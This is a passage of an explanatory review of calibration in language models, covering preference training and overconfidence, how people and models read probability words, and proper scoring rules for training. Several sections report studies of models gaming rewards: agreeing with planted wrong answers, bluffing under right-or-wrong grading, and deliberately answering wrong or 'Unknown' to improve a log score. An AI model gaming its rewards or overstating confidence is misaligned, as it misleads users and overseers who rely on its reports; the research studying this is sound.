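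Unlike Fein and colleagues, they also trained writers, using two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The table shows the results for the larger one, Llama 3, on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The last column adds the error to the accuracy, which gives the average stated confidence if the model was overconfident throughout, and otherwise an upper limit:

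| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 41.1% | 46.1 points | 87% |
| Standard preference training | 46.5% | 42.5 points | 89% |
| Same, with some prompts asking for a confidence score | 44.1% | 54.8 points | 99% |
| Same prompts, retrained reward model | 47.0% | 39.9 points | 87% |
| Same prompts, adjusted rewards | 44.6% | 34.9 points | 79% |

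The most informative comparison is between the third and fourth rows, because the writers trained on the same prompts and only the reward model differed. With the ordinary reward model, the writer's stated confidence rose to almost complete certainty, though it got fewer than half the questions right. Leng and colleagues had retrained the other reward model to favour high confidence on responses that people had preferred and low confidence on responses they had rejected. The stated confidence of the writer trained with that model did not change. This is good evidence that a reward model that favours confidence can make the writer overconfident.

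The evidence on standard preference training, which never asked for a confidence score, is more mixed. Leng and colleagues say that it made calibration worse, but in their results Llama's calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons. Llama's stated confidence, again calculated as accuracy plus calibration error, rose in all twelve, though by no more than about 2 points. Accuracy usually rose by more than that. On grade-school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, for example, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% while stated confidence rose from about 98% to nearly 100%, so calibration improved only because Llama got better at mathematics. The other model, Mistral, had slightly higher calibration error on direct answers in five of six tests.

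The last row of the table shows a method that leaves the reward model alone. It scores the response without its confidence statement, compares that score with a running average, and adds

2 × (score − average) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

A response that claims 90% confidence gains 0.8 points if it scores one point above average and loses 0.8 if it scores one point below. This formula produced the lowest calibration error in the table, but the writer had lowered its stated confidence on everything, and on TruthfulQA that confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The formula also encourages exaggeration, because a writer that expects to score above average gains most by claiming 100%, even if it is far from sure.

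### Rewarding agreement and confident words

Sahoo's experiment, presented at a 2026 workshop on calibration, built the bad incentives in on purpose. It trained Qwen3-8B to agree with wrong answers planted in the prompt. Agreeing earned 1 point, contradicting cost 1 point and hedging earned 0.2. Words that expressed high certainty earned up to 0.5 more. After 750 training steps, Sahoo tested the model on 1,000 MMLU questions and compared it with the original model and with one that had trained on correct trivia answers:

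| Model | Calibration error | Largest error in any confidence band | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.097 | 0.199 | 55.6% |
| Trained on correct answers | 0.099 | 0.213 | 53.9% |
| Rewarded for agreement and certainty | 0.103 | 0.223 | 54.9% |

The calibration error rose by 0.006, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), so this result does not show the collapse named in the paper's title. Sahoo also corrected all three models' probabilities after training and points out that the model rewarded for agreement still had a larger error (0.042) than the one trained on correct answers (0.037). But the original model had the largest error after correction, 0.060.

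This result doesn't show that such rewards are harmless, because Sahoo measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the options A to D, not from its wording. The reward for certainty applied to words, so the model could have learned to write "definitely" more often without those probabilities changing. The test questions also contained no planted answers for the model to agree with.

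The training may also have been too short. By the formula for the best trade-off, with a penalty weight of 0.1, a 2-point advantage for agreeing over contradicting should eventually multiply the odds of agreeing by hundreds of millions. Sahoo reports that the original model tended to resist the planted answers, correcting two of three in a small check. He suggests that longer training would have had a larger effect. If a model rarely agrees with wrong answers at the start, there are also few examples of agreement for the training to reward.

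### Does preference training cause overconfidence?

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that training on ratings makes models sound more confident. According to the paper, raters favour complete, polished answers and mark down those that admit ignorance. Reward models learn these preferences, and the models trained with them learn to sound as if they know. The paper is a philosophical argument with no new measurements, but experiments by other researchers support parts of it. Annotators chose hedged texts slightly less often than plain ones, the reward models tested by Fein and colleagues penalised hedges heavily, and the model trained by Leng and colleagues learned to claim near-certainty.

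DeVilling also explains why good calibration scores may not help users. A model could give 50 answers with an internal confidence of 70%, get 35 right, and still introduce every one with "The answer is". Its probabilities would be perfectly calibrated, but readers would see no sign of doubt, and Sahoo's test would not detect the problem.

Truth also affects the reward, so DeVilling goes too far in describing a system in which it has no influence. The three 8-billion-parameter models that Fein and colleagues tested picked plain right answers over plain wrong ones about three quarters of the time, and preference training made Llama considerably more accurate at mathematics. Confidence still affects the reward, but truth often outweighs it when the two answers differ clearly in quality.

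Much of the overconfidence also seems to come from earlier stages of training. Before any preference training, Leng and colleagues' Llama model gave confidence scores of about 98% for its direct answers to grade-school mathematics problems, but 12% of those answers were right. By then it had learned from a large body of text and from example answers. If those examples stated their answers plainly, the model could have learned to sound sure without a rater penalising hedges. Fein and colleagues likewise warn that the starting model, the training algorithm and the way developers sample its answers may all affect which biases a trained model has.

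Preference training can also increase hedging. If raters preferred the hedged version 55% of the time, perhaps because their instructions stressed caution, the same calculation shows a 40% hedging rate rising to 83%. The writer that hedged 15% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones would now hedge 57% and 93%. Its readers would have to check most of its right answers too, or learn to ignore its hedges.

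Attempts to correct overconfidence can also overcorrect. When Leng and colleagues increased the strength of their reward adjustment from 0.5 to 1, Llama's calibration error on easy science questions fell from 7.0 points to 0.9, but at a strength of 2 it rose to 3.2. That rise would be expected if the stronger adjustment had made the model underconfident, though calibration error doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low. Fein and colleagues' repaired reward models still preferred the hedged version of a right answer in roughly a quarter to nearly half of the cases where they correctly identified the answer as right. Zhou and colleagues' retraining overcorrected a reward model based on Llama 3.1 in the same way as their Qwen judge. After retraining, the reward model was right on 77% of ordinary pairs but 84% of pairs in which the biasing features favoured the worse response.

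Whether a writer drifts towards too few or too many hedges can therefore depend on a small gap in the reward model's scores. Developers can measure that gap before training the writer by scoring right and wrong answers with and without a hedge.

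## What people and models take probability words to mean

A scorer can't tell whether a writer hedged by the right amount without knowing what probability the hedge expresses. Suppose a planner calls ten claims "likely" and six prove true. The planner is well calibrated if "likely" means 60%, but overconfident by 20 points if it means 80%. More claims would help rule out bad luck, but they wouldn't show which percentage the planner meant.

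Verbal probability expressions are words and phrases that stand for a probability, such as "likely" or "a slight chance". Since at least the 1960s, researchers have asked people what percentages they attach to these expressions.

### A "serious possibility" of invasion

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalls telling a State Department official that this meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

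Kent proposed a fixed vocabulary in which "almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75% (give or take 12 points) and "probably not" about 30%. The vocabulary treated "likely" and "we believe" as synonyms for "probable". Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that such definitions gave language a false precision. They added that many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway, and Kent reluctantly accepted this point.

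Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to find out how far they already agreed. Wark counted an expression as having a consensus if at least 70% of answers fell within 10 points of the most common one. These are some of the analysts' results:

| Expression | Most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|
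| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% |
| Believe | 70% | 55% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

"Probably" and "likely" therefore had fairly firm meanings, at least within one profession. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989) later found that expressions built on "probable" and "likely" were numerically equivalent. But Wark's definition of consensus allows two people to differ by 20 points, as much as the calibrated and overconfident planners differ in the example.

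### Differences between readers and between topics

Even for one person, a probability word can cover a range of probabilities, and a single percentage can't show how wide that range is. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, measured this by showing people two spinners, with probabilities displayed as areas, and asking which one a word described better and by how much. From these judgments, the researchers gave each probability a value from 0, where the word doesn't fit at all, to 1, where it fits perfectly. For one person, "likely" might have a value of 0 at 40%, 1 at 75% and 0.5 at 90%. The values predicted the same person's answers in a second task but differed widely between people.

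*A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes research in which participants gave the lowest and highest probability each word could mean. The typical range was about 10 percentage points for "almost certain" and over 50 for "possible". In another study, about a quarter of people thought "unlikely" fitted better the closer the probability came to zero, while two thirds thought it fitted best at some higher value. The first group would consider a 1% chance an excellent example of "unlikely", but the second might consider it too low.

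The meaning also depends on how common people think the event is. The US National Weather Service allowed its forecasters to use "chance" only for a 30% to 50% probability of rain. But this definition evidently did not carry over to medical statements, where weather forecasters took "chance" to mean, on average, 39% for a twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken and 18% for a flu shot having life-threatening effects.

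Readers may have good reason to make this adjustment, since severe reactions to a flu shot are rare. But it means a scorer can't safely use one table of percentages for every topic. "Likely" may express a higher probability in an argument about a common outcome than in one about a rare outcome.

### Printed keys in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that assesses climate research, publishes a key to the probability words in its reports. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested the key on 223 volunteers. The volunteers read 13 sentences, most taken unchanged from the 2007 report, and estimated the probabilities its authors had intended. Some saw no key, some could open it at any time, and others saw a numerical range beside each probability word.

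Being able to open the key made little difference. For the four main terms, 6% of the ranges people gave fell entirely within the official limits without the key, and 14% did so with it. Putting a range in the sentence helped more:

| Term | Official meaning | Median estimate, no range in the sentence | Median estimate, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
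| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Even with the official limits in front of them, people put 41% of their best estimates outside those limits, down from 53%. Attitudes to climate change were not consistently linked to how people interpreted the words, so disagreement with the science probably doesn't explain these estimates.

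Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes a larger study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people took the IPCC's probability words to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting numerical ranges in the sentences again brought people's estimates closer to the official meanings, and made their interpretations more similar across languages.

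Part of the problem was the IPCC's choice of ranges. Budescu and colleagues worked out new ranges from how Americans said they used the words, then tested them on Australian and British answers. About 40% of those answers fitted the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones. Some of the gain came from widening the ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely", which made them fit more answers but tell readers less.

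### How models interpret the words

A language-model judge that grades calibration also has to interpret these words. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of how 94 people and ten models interpret them. The researchers put 14 expressions in sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked what probability Maria had in mind.

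Each answer's score was the percentage of human answers that matched it. Individual people averaged 17.6, GPT-4 averaged 24.4, and always giving the most common human answer would have scored 27.6. Seven of the ten models scored higher than the average person. Unusual interpretations score low on this measure, so the higher scores show that those models gave more typical answers, not that they understood the words better.

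The models did worse when the sentences contained facts they could check, such as the capital of Peru. They were still asked what the speaker believed, but the six best models' answers averaged 7 points lower when the statement was false. For "possible", the gap reached 49.5 points. The gap was much smaller for people.

A judge with this bias would overlook some miscalibration. If a writer called a false claim "likely", the judge would take the word to mean a lower probability than usual, so the writer would seem less overconfident than they were.

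*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people in earlier studies and gave similar but usually slightly higher percentages. The largest gap was again for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. The human average is misleading because some people put "possible" near zero and others near 50%.

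Models also interpreted opposite terms more symmetrically. Their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96%, compared with 85% for humans. The expressions appeared in isolation, so the results don't show whether newer models still confuse a speaker's belief with their own.

### How models use the words

A model's probability words can be informative even if their meanings are unusual. If a model wrote "perhaps" only when its confidence was about 80%, regular users could learn what the word meant. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (May 2026) tested 13 models for this kind of consistency on 11 collections of questions.

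The researchers told the models to answer briefly and use no more than one epistemic marker per sentence when unsure. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and used another model to check whether the new answers contradicted the sentence. If two of ten did, for example, they put the model's confidence at 80%. For each marker, they then averaged the confidence across all the sentences in a collection that contained that marker.

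Within one collection of questions, a marker's average confidence predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with a typical error of 8 to 16 points, depending on the model. When the average was applied to a different collection, the error rose to between 12 and 29 points. For 12 of the 13 models, confidence varied more between collections for the same marker than between markers within a collection, though often only slightly more. The kind of question mattered about as much as the choice of word. Most models were also more confident when they used the same marker on easier collections, much as people take "chance" to mean a higher probability when an event is common.

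Most models ranked their markers fairly consistently across collections, but the rankings included sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it barely changed for Qwen3-1.7B. Users of the first two models could therefore learn much more from whether the model hedged than from which hedge it chose.

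These results concern short answers from models instructed to hedge, so results for longer arguments could differ. They also cover only faithful calibration, not whether the models' answers were correct.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled the percentages people assign to 115 probability expressions and used them to predict, from a model's wording, which of its answers were correct. The predictions beat chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, but were worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics.

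They then fitted a separate dictionary to each model, choosing the percentages that best predicted its accuracy. Software could use such a dictionary to decide which answers need checking. But people who see only the word "likely" will still interpret it as they usually do. The May study also suggests that a dictionary fitted to one kind of question may not suit another.

Models hedge more in Japanese than in English, but Rathi and colleagues found that Japanese speakers' greater reliance on hedged answers cancelled out the benefit of the extra hedging. Belem and colleagues warn that "probable" and "very likely" may mean different things in English and Chinese. A gap between a model's percentages for the Chinese words and Americans' percentages for the English ones may therefore come from the languages rather than the model.

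### Numbers, dictionaries and ranges

A writer who is about 70% sure of the bypass could make the meaning clearer in several ways:

| Remedy | Conclusion | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "There is a 70% chance that the bypass will cut traffic." | May look more precise than the evidence allows |
| Fixed dictionary | "The bypass will probably cut traffic", with a key elsewhere | Restricts the writer, and readers may ignore the key |
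| Word and range | "The bypass will probably (60–80%) cut traffic." | Makes the sentence harder to read |
| Distribution over meanings | "The bypass will probably cut traffic", after software has estimated how readers will interpret it | Requires data on readers, who still see only a word |

Confidence is easiest to score when it is stated as a number. In a survey of 442 students that Wallsten and Budescu describe, 70% preferred to receive information about uncertainty as numbers, but 65% preferred to use words when telling others about it. Worrying about false precision is reasonable, since success in seven of ten towns is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. Writing "about 70%" at least shows readers that the number isn't exact.

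A fixed dictionary keeps the prose natural, but the score depends on which dictionary the scorer uses. The planner's "likely" claims came true 60% of the time. That is within the 60% to 80% range from Wark's survey, but slightly below Kent's range of 63% to 87% and the IPCC's "above 66%". A fair scorer would have to tell writers in advance which dictionary applies.

Putting a range beside the word avoids that dispute, and earlier experiments suggest that it reduces trust in the writer little if at all. Budescu recommends a default range for each word, such as 60% to 85% for "likely", which authors could narrow to 65% to 75% if the evidence allowed. People in the 2009 experiment responded to narrower ranges by giving narrower ones themselves. However, writers could avoid looking miscalibrated by choosing wide ranges. A range of 60% to 80% would make the planner look calibrated whether six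 or eight of the ten claims came true.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) take the fourth approach in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*. They represent a statement's confidence as a distribution of the probabilities that readers might take from it. If half of readers think "likely" means 60% and half think it means 80%, the average is 70%, although no reader thinks it means 70%. Their software adjusts the average to match the model's accuracy more closely, finds hedges with a similar average and spread, and has a language model rewrite the answer using them. This improved calibration by up to 58% on the kinds of question used to fit the adjustment.

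However, language models rated the hedges, so the improvement may be smaller for human readers. The type of curve Yeh and colleagues use also can't represent the two common readings of "possible".

A scorer who has only the writer's words can sometimes reach a verdict by trying several plausible meanings. If only four of the planner's ten "likely" claims had come true, the result would have fallen short whether "likely" meant 60% or 80%, though ten claims are too few to rule out bad luck. With six or seven, the verdict depends on which meaning the planner intended, and the scorer would need to have asked for a number before the results came in.

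## Scoring rules that reward honest confidence

Once a writer has stated their confidence as a number, a scorer can compare it with the outcome, but some scoring methods reward exaggeration. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. A planner who is 70% sure that the bypass will work has an expected penalty of 0.42 for saying 70%, but only 0.30 for claiming certainty. Under a proper scoring rule, no other answer would give the planner a better expected score than 70%.

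### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier loss is the square of that distance. If a writer believes a claim with probability *p* and states confidence *c*, the expected loss is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

Multiplying this out gives p − 2pc + c², which is the same as

(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The choice of *c* affects only the first part, which is zero when *c* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so reporting honestly gives the lowest expected loss. The planner now expects to lose 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.30 by claiming certainty.

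The first part is also the price of misreporting. Exaggerating by 30 points costs 0.09, but exaggerating by 5 points costs only 0.0025.

The logarithmic score is ln *c* if the claim is true and ln(1 − *c*) if it is false, so higher is better and zero is the maximum. The expected score is

p ln c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c)

The slope of the expected logarithmic score is (p − c) / (c(1 − c)), which is positive when *c* is below *p* and negative when it is above, so the best report is again *c* = *p*. The two rules differ most near certainty. If a claim is false, having said 99.9% instead of 99% lowers the logarithmic score by 2.3 points but adds less than 0.02 to the Brier loss. A writer who claims 100% and is wrong gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, so developers cap the confidence that goes into the formula.

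### A bonus for sounding sure

Honesty stops being the best policy if the score also rewards persuasiveness and confident claims persuade more. Suppose a writer earns a bonus of λ per unit of stated confidence, much as a reward model that dislikes hedges might give. The writer then wants to minimise

(c − p)² + p(1 − p) − λc

The slope is 2(c − p) − λ, which is zero at

c = p + λ/2

If that comes to more than 1, the best report is 1. With a belief of 0.6 and a bonus of 0.2, the best report is 0.7.

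A writer with that bonus gains by overstating their confidence by 10 points, or by claiming certainty if they are at least 90% sure. Readers who knew the size of the bonus could subtract 10 points from most claims, but they couldn't tell whether a claim of 100% came from someone who was 90% sure or 99% sure. The exaggeration adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier loss, so it would be hard to detect in a short record.

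A scorer can reduce the exaggeration by giving the Brier loss more weight. With a weight of *w*, the best report is p + λ/(2w), so a weight of 5 cuts the exaggeration from 10 points to 2. Leaving persuasiveness out of the score removes the exaggeration.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Most tests of language models don't ask for a confidence level. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for "I don't know". They argue that optimising models for such tests teaches them to bluff, as students do in exams.

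They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each error and stating the threshold *t* in the instructions. A model with a chance *p* of being right then expects this many points from answering:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The result is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the paper misprints this as 2), and 9 points at 90%. Some national exams, such as India's JEE, already subtract points for wrong answers.

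A single threshold is a coarse way to score arguments. With a threshold of 75%, a planner who is 70% sure should say nothing about the bypass, and one who is 76% sure has no reason to sound less certain than one who is 99% sure. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" leave out degrees of uncertainty.

Averaging over many thresholds makes the score depend on the degree of confidence again. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that honest confidence is optimal under the resulting rule. For example, suppose an examiner picks a threshold *t* at random with density 2(1 − *t*), which favors low thresholds, and a model that states confidence *c* answers whenever *t* is below *c*. On average, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − *c*)² and a wrong one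 earns −*c*². In both cases, the score is the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the Brier loss.

### Training models on what readers believe

Researchers have used such rules to train models. Two trials from 2024 rewarded a model for how its text affected a reader, so the training could also change the text's tone and level of detail.

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs about trivia topics. They first had it write many paragraphs on each topic. Another model summarised these, giving each claim a confidence level based on how often it appeared. They trained Llama on the summaries, then trained it further with a simulated reader, which was shown a paragraph and gave probabilities for the possible answers to a related question. Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader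 gave to the right answer.

They compared this writer with one trained on the same questions to be factually correct. Both simulated and human readers made better calibrated forecasts after reading the calibrated writer's paragraphs, and their forecasts were at least about as accurate. The benefit carried over to science questions and, in an automated test, to biographies of 500 people. But the readers were told to ignore what they already knew, so the trial doesn't show how the text would affect councillors with views of their own.

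*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) used a simulated listener that accepted or rejected each answer after seeing only the words around it. Training favoured right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected, and treated an accepted wrong answer as the worst result.

Five people then judged responses to trivia questions whose answers they didn't know. Of nearly 80 responses from each model, they accepted 17 wrong ones from the trained model and 32 from the original. They accepted almost the same number of right ones, 30 from the trained model and 31 from the original. The trained model sometimes sounded rude when it was right (it explained one answer with "Pearl Harbor. Duh.") and hedged more when it was wrong.

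It also gave less information. In an automated test on trivia questions, the share with no answer rose from under 1% to 25%. On TruthfulQA, its truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, while its informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90. That may be a good trade-off for a medical assistant, but an argument that ends in "I don't know" is of little use to a council.

### Training models to state a number

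Two trials applied scoring rules directly to stated confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. The model answered first and then gave a confidence from 0 to 10, and the logarithmic score rewarded only the confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. It removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. Its reward, called RLCR, was one point for a right answer minus the Brier loss.

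The table gives calibration error in percentage points. The comparison model is the untrained one for Bani-Harouni and colleagues, and one trained only to be correct for Damani and colleagues:

| Trial and test questions | Comparison model | Trained with a scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues: TriviaQA | 34.6 | 2.3 |
| Same model, medical exams | 44.8 | 11.5 |
| Same model, common-sense questions | 28.2 | 29.3 |
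| Damani and colleagues: HotpotQA | 37 | 3 |
| Same model, six other collections | 46 | 21 |

Calibration improved greatly on the kind of question used in training, while accuracy fell little or not at all. Damani and colleagues' model answered 62.1% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for the model trained only to be correct. The scoring rule seems to account for most of the improvement in calibration, because prompting the comparison model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 37 points to 34.

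Results on new kinds of questions were mixed. An average gap of 21 points is still large, and the trivia model's calibration didn't improve on common-sense questions. Training a model this way on trivia might not improve its calibration when it forecasts traffic.

Other methods can also do well on familiar questions. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a small program to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer was right. Its calibration error on TriviaQA was only 1.9 points, but it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

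### Why calibration can't be the only goal

Damani and colleagues needed the extra point for correctness because a model can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, a model that honestly states *p* as its confidence has an expected Brier loss of p(1 − p), which is zero when *p* is zero. With the extra point, the model earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

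The logarithmic score doesn't combine with correctness as safely. Even with one point for a right answer, a model that is less than about 65% sure has an expected total below zero, and can score higher by deliberately answering wrong. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoided this problem by holding each answer fixed while training the confidence.

Tan and colleagues showed that models do learn this trick. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 with different rewards on a similar modified version of HotpotQA, and measured its accuracy by difficulty:

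| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model trained with the logarithmic score gave up most often on hard questions, as the theory predicts, and some models ended up answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence. But the effect varied with the data. On one set of math problems, the same combination of correctness and logarithmic score lowered accuracy by only 2 to 6 points.

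Giving the Brier loss twice the weight of correctness also made it worthwhile to answer wrongly on purpose, this time when the model was less than 50% sure. A developer who increases that weight to counteract a persuasiveness bonus must therefore also increase the reward for correctness.

### Hedging by rewriting, and confidence in debates

The rewriting software by Yeh and colleagues adds suitable hedges to a model's answers without training the model. It can start from various estimates of confidence, such as how often the model gives the same answer in 20 attempts. It then corrects the estimate by logistic regression on questions with known answers, which finds the logistic curve with the best logarithmic score on those questions.

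Agreement between repeated answers worked best of the three kinds of estimate they tried. It cut calibration error by 30% to 62% on average, depending on which questions they used for the correction and for the test. The method also did better than telling a model to hedge. But if a model gives the same wrong answer 20 times, the estimate will be too high, and the correction can fix this only if such errors follow a pattern.

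*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* used a logarithmic reward to train models that argue with one another. Five copies of a model answered a question and revised their answers over several rounds, seeing the others' answers and stated confidence. The reward combined correctness with calibration. Average accuracy over six collections of questions was:

| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
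| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |

Ordinary debate did worse than a simple vote, and debate with trained confidence did slightly better. Some of that gain could come from training in general. In a closer comparison, where both versions were trained and started from a more varied set of answers, the confidence reward added about 1.4 points on average.

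The paper also proves that giving confident answers more weight moves beliefs towards the truth on average. The proof assumes that more confident answers are more often right and that models update by a form of counting, so it doesn't cover models that respond to the quality of one another's reasons.

### Scoring the premises of an argument

All these trials depended on questions with known answers, and none of them rewarded a model for arguing a case. To apply a scoring rule to an argument, a scorer would have to divide it into claims, get a probability for each, and find out which were true. The bypass argument might contain these:

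| Claim | How to settle it |
|---|---|
| Traffic fell in seven of ten comparable towns | Check the records now |
| The bypass will cut traffic here | Wait three years, if the council builds it |
| If those towns are a good guide, the bypass will probably work | Collect many similar cases |
| Quieter streets matter more than the farmland under the road | No event would settle it |

A writer can be calibrated about every premise and still overconfident about the conclusion. Suppose the plan works only if the road opens on time, drivers use it, and the town doesn't grow much. If each has an independent 80% chance, the chance of all three is

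0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

So if the premises are independent, they give the whole plan only a 51% probability. If they aren't, the probability could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, and a scorer would also need to ask the writer for the joint probability.

The conclusion can also be true when the argument for it fails. Suppose traffic falls 90% of the time when all three premises hold, and 30% of the time when at least one doesn't. The chance that it falls is then 0.512 × 0.9 + 0.488 × 0.3, or about 61%. A scorer who looked only at the outcome would sometimes give the writer credit even though a premise was false.

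To score the inference itself, the scorer could ask the writer how likely the conclusion is if all the premises are true, and apply the Brier loss only when the premises turn out to be true. The writer still does best by answering honestly, as long as they can't influence which cases count. But one bypass provides at most one result, so it would take many similar arguments to show whether a writer judges inferences well.

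### Claims that nothing settles

If the council rejects the bypass, nobody will find out whether it would have worked. The scorer could use an expert panel's estimate instead, but the writer would then minimise the expected loss by predicting that estimate. If the panel is prone to the confidence heuristic and reads the argument first, the writer could also raise the estimate by sounding sure. The panel should make its estimate before it sees how confident the writer is.

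The same problem arises when a language model decides which claims are true. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that a language-model judge or a reward model could supply the verdicts for their method. If that judge rejects correct claims because they are hedged, as GPT-4o often did in EMBER, the scoring rule would reward the writer for matching the judge's mistakes.

Value claims can't be checked against an outcome. Band and colleagues filtered out subjective claims when they scored biographies claim by claim. That is sensible for biographies, but in an argument about the bypass it could remove the main disagreement. A scorer could instead ask whether most residents prefer quiet streets to farmland, which a survey could settle. But that is a different question, because a writer can consistently believe that the majority is wrong. It seems better to leave the value claim out of the calibration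 score and judge the reasons for it separately.

Writers can also improve their scores by choosing claims that are easier to get right. Band and colleagues found that their calibrated models made more claims that were correct but less precise, which raised measured accuracy. A writer could likewise replace "the bypass will cut traffic by 15%" with "the bypass will affect traffic" and be right almost every time. Giving all writers the same questions in advance would prevent this, though it would make the task more like an exam than an argument.

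### Calibrated but uninformative

A perfectly calibrated writer may still tell readers very little. If 70% of bypasses work, a planner who gives every bypass a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier loss of 0.21. Another planner, forecasting the same bypasses, correctly gives 60% of them a 90% chance and the rest a 40% chance. This planner is also perfectly calibrated but has a lower average loss, 0.15, and the forecasts are more useful to a council deciding which roads to build.

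Like the bolder stock advisor, a writer who says 95% when the honest figure is 70% still looks better on most single claims. It takes roughly 40 independent claims before a writer who says 70% has about a 95% chance of being ahead. Few people who score an argument have a record of that many claims by its author.

A long record also wouldn't show which of two arguments is better. If one writer reaches 70% by studying ten comparable towns and another by consulting an astrologer, they get the same score for that claim whatever happens to the traffic, so a reader still has to judge their reasons.
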